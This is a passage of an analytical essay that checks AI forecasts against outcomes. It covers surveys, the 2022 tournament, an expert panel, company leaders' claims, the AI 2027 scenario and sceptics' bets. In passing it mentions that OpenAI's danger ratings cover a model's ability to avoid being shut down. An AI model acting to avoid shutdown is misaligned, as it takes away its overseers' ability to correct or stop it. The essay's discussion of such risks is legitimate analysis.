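AI seems weakest at deciding what is worth doing, even within mathematics. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that he was trying to solve a problem as part of a broader programme, and that models "don't have broader agendas". Litt said in August that the high-quality work models were doing was a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. Both spoke before the Riemann proof, but a person chose that problem and guided the search.

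Kai Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a 2024 talk, Aaronson predicted that AI built with current methods would match the best people within years at any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from. He did not extend the claim to everything people do, so his prediction allows for Williams's suggestion. The results in mathematics support Aaronson's prediction. They should also raise the estimated probability that AGI is close, since proofs like these are more likely if it is. But someone who expects AGI late because models can't learn a job over several months could have expected the proofs too, so the increase should be smaller than the fame of the Riemann hypothesis might suggest.

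## Surveys and tournaments checked against outcomes

Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check so many of the answers. Four larger studies cover a wider range of subjects, and enough of their questions have resolved to compare the forecasts with events. In each study the organisers put the same questions to a whole group and kept all the answers. This avoids a weakness of famous predictions, which people often remember because they were badly wrong.

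### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey that AI researchers answered in 2016, a year before the transformer design was published. They estimated when AI would reach human level and when it would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and producing a bestseller. For each task, they gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.

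In February 2023, an analyst judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, when the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Scott Alexander marked the list separately and concluded in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

The total came out right partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out:

| Median forecast for early 2022 | Achieved by February 2023 | Not achieved |
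|---|---|---|
| At least an even chance (8 tasks) | Winning at poker, answering factual questions, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar objects | Folding laundry, winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes |
| Less than an even chance (24 tasks) | Writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, transcribing speech, turning a photograph into video, explaining its moves in a game | 18 others |

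The researchers overestimated AI in video games and housework and underestimated it in language and code. Their mistakes about games were the opposite of the famous underestimates of chess and Go programs. One reason may be that no major laboratory made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. The survey was about what a laboratory could do if it chose, but a marker can only check what laboratories have done and published, so the count of ten is probably too low.

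Several judgments about whether AI had achieved a task were open to dispute. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the champion. Models could write a sorting program in Python, but they had trained on public code that included such programs, and the task allowed only a specification and some examples. The analyst found no good evidence that ChatGPT's essays earned high marks in schools, but other people thought AI had clearly achieved that task.

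These disputes matter because the score depends on so few tasks. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. If every wait they predicted had been 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if every wait had been shorter by the same factor, 0.29. That suggests they had the general pace about right. But counting the school essays as achieved would change that task's squared error from (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, to (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Over 32 tasks, that would raise the score to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% for every task. The scoring method was also harsh on the researchers, since it treated any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%.

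The respondents seem not to have thought hard about each task. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of succeeding was exactly ten years away. Wording also affected the answers. Researchers gave a median of 40 years when asked when there would be an even chance of human-level AI existing, but a median of 30% when asked how likely it was within 40 years.

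Luck may also partly explain the good result in 2016. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers put several of the same tasks about five years away, and ChatGPT did some of them within months. AI could clearly already do at least one task on the list.

For 28 of the 32 tasks, the date by which the original survey gave AI an even chance of success had passed by mid-2026, so checking the list again would be a much better test. The longest forecast was 50 years, for AI that could both think up and prove theorems good enough for leading journals. AI has proved theorems of that standard about forty years earlier than forecast, although people posed the most famous ones.

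### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts for those questions with the outcomes.

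Two of the main AI questions were about mathematics. The others were about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY, a test of how well a model understands long passages.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
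| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts more on such questions, about 65 times as much if the four results were independent. But better language models contributed to all four, so the results are far from independent, and the experts' real advantage may be little more than a single question would give them.

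The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected companies to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but companies captured 0.01 million.

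The same superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so general skepticism about new technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so trusting the experts instead would have given more accurate forecasts for AI and less accurate ones for climate. The results may have differed because a company can raise a benchmark score by releasing a new model, but has to build plants to make hydrogen or capture carbon.

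An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, though the author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the findings.

Most of the questions in the 2022 tournament are still open. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

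### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The website AI Digest recruited a very different group for its survey for 2025, finding the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If people are alarmed about AI because they overestimate it, this group's forecasts for the following year should have been too high.

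| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
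| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. As with FrontierMath, late respondents could take into account o3's result on SWE-bench, where it had already raised the best score to 71.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to keep quiet about strong results because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

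Forecasts of annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, were much further off. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' combined annualised revenue at the start was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that level, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

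Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Some thought job losses and safety worries would push AI up the list of national problems during 2025, but its share rose only slightly.

About a third of those who answered each question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome on each of the five benchmarks, with an average of 81%, but only 58% did on revenue. The benchmark average is very close to 80%, but it rests on five tests of calibration, not several hundred, because everyone's range for a given benchmark was tested against the same outcome.

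The survey also covered the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and 65% for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding being shut down. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Respondents mainly underestimated how much a model could help someone without expertise.

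On this evidence, the group's alarm did not come from overestimating what AI would do in the next year. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but were about as accurate.

A forecaster can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with people who expect AGI soon to differing views on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. Someone with his view could have predicted every score in the table without changing their date for AGI.

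### A panel that answers every month

Murphy and colleagues set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel because few people had systematically recorded what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expected of AI. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, and the public group has about 1,400 members. Sarma and colleagues see an advantage in surveying the same people repeatedly, because it shows how individuals revise their forecasts. A change between two separate surveys may only mean that different people answered.

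In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

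A reader of the Institute's post objected that the set had only 15 problems. The top four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck can easily move a model's score by 12 percentage points. The question was also about the best score by any model, which makes a lucky result more likely. Luck might explain a model solving five problems when the experts expected about two, but it could hardly explain a score of 53%, which would mean solving eight.

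In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

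The time horizon would have to double about every 216 days to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the eight months that remained. The median expert therefore expected slower growth than even METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days. At the pace since 2023, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to the six hours that Todd, a panel member, had forecast.

Other forecasts from the panel were too low by smaller amounts. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

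Panellists have also come to expect AI to have a greater long-run impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individual forecasts changed little. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

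### The panel's dates for AGI

The 2026 survey was also the source of the panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely, so the experts' overall chances are lower:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
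| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Superforecasters' estimates have changed more than experts' have. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, while the five domain experts gave 46%. The panel's superforecasters now give slightly more than 40% to AGI by that year, about the same as the experts. The superforecasters' figure has doubled in less than four years, although the two questions resolve differently and the groups have different members.

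The experts expected AGI to come long after AI could program well. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 (superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037), twenty years before their median date for AGI. A panellist who learned that the software date was several years too late could therefore reasonably move the AGI date by much less. The experts gave both dates before the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

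AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether this shift reflects what AI has achieved or the old habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years. The survey's 2047 and the panel's 2050 were both 24 years away at the time of the forecast. If the panel's median is still 24 years ahead in 2030, habit will be the better explanation.

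### Which groups came closest

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

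The 2022 tournament supports Todd in placing experts above superforecasters on AI. The panel's results through 2025 are also consistent with that ranking, since the two groups usually agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress. But by spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour software tasks and AGI, so a ranking based on older forecasts may not hold for newer ones. Todd's comparison is also a judgement about a few questions rather than a score. Company leaders made many of their forecasts in speeches and interviews, without the fixed wording and probabilities that the panel used.

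The choice of questions limits what any such ranking can show. Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks, which organisers choose because a score gives a clear answer. Developers also find it easiest to improve what they can score. The 2016 list was more varied, with tasks such as assembling LEGO and beating a human in a five-kilometre race. The study that used it was the only one of the four to find no overall tendency to underestimate AI, but it also covered an earlier period, so the variety of tasks may not fully explain the result.

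Naam's findings suggest that questions about ordinary work would have produced smaller surprises, or surprises in the other direction. The gap he found between METR's benchmark and OpenAI's internal work is even wider at Google, where it is 41-fold. A forecaster who underestimated the horizon on the benchmark could still have overestimated it for this messier work.

Revenue is the best evidence that people underestimated more than AI's test scores, because it came from customers paying for the systems. Even AI Digest's respondents expected only about half of what the companies earned. But AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment, which is what Todd and most other forecasters expected.

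## Predictions by companies, alarmed observers and sceptics

Most people learn what to expect of AI from company heads, people who warn about the technology, and critics who think both groups exaggerate, rather than from surveys. A fair comparison treats all three groups the same way, checking the exact words of each prediction against what had happened by its deadline. A writer called jessicata collects and checks predictions this way every year on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI. Four of the six claims in this table come from that collection.

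| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence "next year for sure", if not sooner | End of 2026 | Not by early December |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly met, in software |
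| Bryan Caplan, January 2023: no AI will get an A on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Lost |
| Gary Marcus, 2025: no system will do more than four of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |

### Company leaders

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also said that within twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of the code, but he didn't say whose. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading the prediction was plainly wrong. Amodei later said that it had come true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with.

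By Anthropic's own figures, the prediction seems to have come true about a year late, even on the narrow reading. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code in June 2026. Claude's share of code contributions passed 90% in September 2026, according to a company filing described in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026). The two measures may differ a little.

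AI can also write 90% of the code without taking over 90% of programmers' work. Europa Press reports that in the three months to September 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If they had still typed as much by hand as before and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been 44/45, or about 98%, even though it had taken over none of their earlier work. Amodei had allowed for something like this, since he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it.

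Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". The best agents still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so he will almost certainly miss his second deadline too. jessicata marks his first claim "mostly false", because AI's uneven abilities make a single verdict difficult.

A forecaster who says "next year" every year deserves little credit for eventually being right. If they give an event a 90% chance each year for ten years, and it happens in the tenth, their Brier score (where lower is better) is (9 × 0.81 + 0.01)/10, or 0.73. Saying 10% every year would have scored 0.09.

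Altman's claim could hardly be wrong, because he wrote only that people "may" see the first such agents. By September 2025 Anthropic was earning more than $500 million a year from its coding agent, Claude Code, so companies were paying for agents' work. Altman also wrote that agents might materially change what companies produce, but there is little sign of that outside software.

Todd suggests a correction for such claims, since most of what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. On the narrow reading, Amodei's 90% took 18 months. How to apply the correction to longer forecasts is less clear. In 2025 Amodei also said that AI would probably be better than almost all people at almost all tasks in two to three years. If leaders' forecasts are up to a year late however far ahead they look, that means 2029 at the latest. If developments take up to three times as long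 as leaders predict, it could mean 2034. Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a small error in a ten-year forecast but a large one in a six-month forecast.

A forecast Anthropic made in 2025 will soon provide a better test. The company predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. The mathematical proofs and week-long software tasks of 2026 show some progress towards the first two conditions. The third looks furthest from being met, because agents still have trouble with complicated professional software.

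### AI 2027

The best-known alarmed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They wanted to make claims concrete enough to check.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that the events in the scenario would probably happen in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but not the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a slightly smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year, yet the event will probably come later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and those of his colleagues as the late 2020s or early 2030s. It compares the scenario to an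 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of things moving that fast.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. It gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company was worth $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

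Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% depends on how they averaged. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, most of which was on schedule. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once. This lowered the score of their own scenario. They were more interested in what AI can do with a given amount of computing, which is also what they are least sure about.

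They then lengthened the story's timeline. In the story, the takeover of AI research runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which would put the takeover between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual results were uneven:

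| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Whether the forecasters predicted METR's time horizons accurately depends on which of their forecasts is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. It is fair to judge them by the curve they showed the public, and by that measure they were too optimistic.

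By July 2026 a preliminary update put the overall pace at about 75%. In August the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the change came from dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly. The August update also reports some clear misses. The story had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the survey chosen to track public concern about AI showed no increase.

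The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that models with freely available weights would fade away.

### The authors' own dates

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of better results from coding agents.

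The largest change came on 10 November 2026 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which is close to AGI as most surveys define it.

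They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the team's model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

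The authors concluded that the model was wrong, although a result with a 4% chance does sometimes happen. They haven't settled on why it was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same few months of data about one company, and METR considered a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

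Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He is alarmed, but he thinks that some people are overreacting and that others are revising their views months later than they should have. The forecast assumes that companies and governments do not slow down. If either does and no such system appears, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

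### Cotra grades herself

Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 estimate based on brains, publishes her forecasts with probabilities and then marks them. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and 20% for the harder one. Her verdicts on Planned Obsolescence date from 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
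|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player's first 50 hours at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute short: close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Game design | A simple story game: probably done | Ten hours of excellent text adventure: not yet |
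| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they came evenly through the year. There were four by then if the story game and the mathematics paper count, as she considers both beaten in spirit, but only two otherwise, which would be slower than she expected. She also notes that she picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

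The numerical forecasts in her January post on Planned Obsolescence support her conclusion better. She expected the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of roughly 40 hours or more. By November the best models were completing tasks about a working week long.

Her errors were different the year before. For 2025, she predicted scores that were too high on almost every benchmark, but she expected the leading companies' revenue to reach only about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. So her record doesn't show a consistent bias towards hype or caution.

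Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that it would outperform the world's top experts in every field. If neither happens, those forecasts will score 0.01 and 0.0025, while someone who called both impossible will score 0. Those differences are too small to show, from one year's results, which forecaster is better.

### Sceptics

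Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made his bet soon after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams. GPT-4 got an A in March 2023, about two months after the bet and nearly six years before the deadline. Caplan knew how well one model had done, but the bet depended on how fast models were improving, which he did not know.

Marcus did better with a narrower claim. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks such as following a film, answering questions about a novel, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted no single system would do more than four by the end of 2025. jessicata agrees that none did, though AI could perhaps pass the reading task. One commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the coding task too.

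The bet is still open. One of the tasks, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much easier after the mathematics of 2026. But three others require books, screenplays or scientific discoveries good enough to win a major prize. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of those three.

In forum posts from 2025, the sceptic who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% based part of the argument on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from François Chollet's team that people find fairly easy. In April, the sceptic listed the scores of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to o3-mini, all at or near 0%, and noted that a chart of them would be mostly flat. But GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

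A score near zero is a poor measure of the pace of progress, because a model can improve a great deal before it solves its first puzzle. Todd says he made a related mistake in his own forecasts by not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The sceptic had written that a high score within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, and that continued low scores would show slow progress or none. By that standard, the result should raise the sceptic's forecast. The sceptic had also said in advance, reasonably, that no score on these puzzles would prove a system to be AGI. Even if the jump were ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't, a forecast of 0.1% would rise only to about 1%. Someone who starts that low needs a great deal of evidence to change their mind, and so needed very strong reasons for starting there.

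The posts also cited Amodei's missed deadline as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. The miss is a reason to trust his dates less, but it is weak evidence about AI, because company leaders have a motive to overpromise whether or not AGI is close.

### Why lists of predictions disagree

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous set. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The most recent set did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

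Its authors grade themselves and attach no probabilities to their predictions, so their calibration can't be measured. Many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular company buying another, so their success rate shouldn't be compared with 50%. They did best on products and company behaviour and worst on investment and geopolitics. Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. They have also been too sceptical, as when they expected investment in humanoid robots to fade.

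The LessWrong review was harsher about predictions for 2025. Of the 11 it graded, eight overestimated AI. One person predicted that models would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Another predicted that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. The only underestimate was jessicata's own prediction about a word puzzle that models learned to solve.

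Yet Epoch AI found that the median survey forecasts for the same year were about right on benchmarks but much too low on revenue. Both findings can be true because the two methods use forecasts from different people.

Suppose AI will pass some milestone in three years, and five people expect it in one, two, three, four and five years. Their median prediction is right. But a reviewer who grades only the predictions that have come due will find one after a year and a total of two after two years, all too optimistic. The people who expected the milestone too late can be proved wrong only once it has passed, and by then few people may remember what they said.

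Judging forecasts only after their deadlines pass can greatly distort the verdict. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The LessWrong review marks this false, but an OpenAI system solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline. The AI researchers whose median forecast for a similar feat was 2054 were off by about 28 years, yet a reviewer who waits for each deadline would not assess their forecast until 2054.

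Publicity adds to the effect. If thousands of people make guesses and newspapers report the most startling ones, the reported guesses will be too extreme even if the full set is accurate. jessicata notes that people who make notable claims about the next year are more likely than others to expect impressive AI.

Selective searching can also make sceptics look worse than they were. After a surprise such as the Navier–Stokes proof, people look for those who had ruled it out and find remarks like Marcus's about Schmidt. A list of missed deadlines makes enthusiasts look worse in the same way. Cotra's record is more informative than either kind of evidence because she chose her questions before she knew the answers and published the results that went against her.

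## Why experts misjudge AI and which methods do better

The large surveys of AI researchers kept every answer, so selective reporting can't explain their errors. Their predicted dates still contradict each other because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

Each survey had one question about when machines would meet the every-task standard and another about when it would be possible to build machines that could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date, but in each survey it was at least 69 years later. The 2016 dates below come from Scott Alexander's essay in Asterisk, and the others from Sarma and colleagues.

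| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The occupation question came after a list of particular jobs, which may have led respondents to picture the hardest ones. Some may also have thought it required companies to actually use the machines, although it asks only whether such machines could exist. Sarma and colleagues, who are professional analysts, made this mistake, so some busy respondents probably did too.

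Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability, as the 2016 survey had already shown. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports both kinds of answer from the 2023 survey. Respondents asked for a year typically put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 20 years away. Those asked for a probability typically gave 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. For occupations, the first group's median answer was 70 years, while the second group gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

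Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. His evidence includes the 2022 survey, in which researchers expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had already reached that standard in 2019. He also found that the forecast dates for narrower tasks moved back by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The change would have been zero if researchers had kept to their original dates, and six years if they had kept predicting that the tasks were the same number of years away.

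The forecast date for every task moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. The question's wording stayed the same, so it can't easily explain the change, and the direction of the shift is better evidence than either date. But the forecast date for occupations moved 48 years earlier between the same two surveys, which shows that it was never firm. As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one, so its 2047 forecast for every task predates most of the progress that has surprised people.

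Predicted dates have also been unstable on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points. According to Asterisk, forecasters there first expected a modest version of AGI in 2055. They moved the date to 2033 after GPT-3, pushed it most of the way back for no clear reason, and brought it forward again in spring 2022. The main news that spring was a Google paper showing that larger models kept improving about as expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the date.

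### Turning many answers into one date

To get a single date, the survey's analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year when the average reached 50%.

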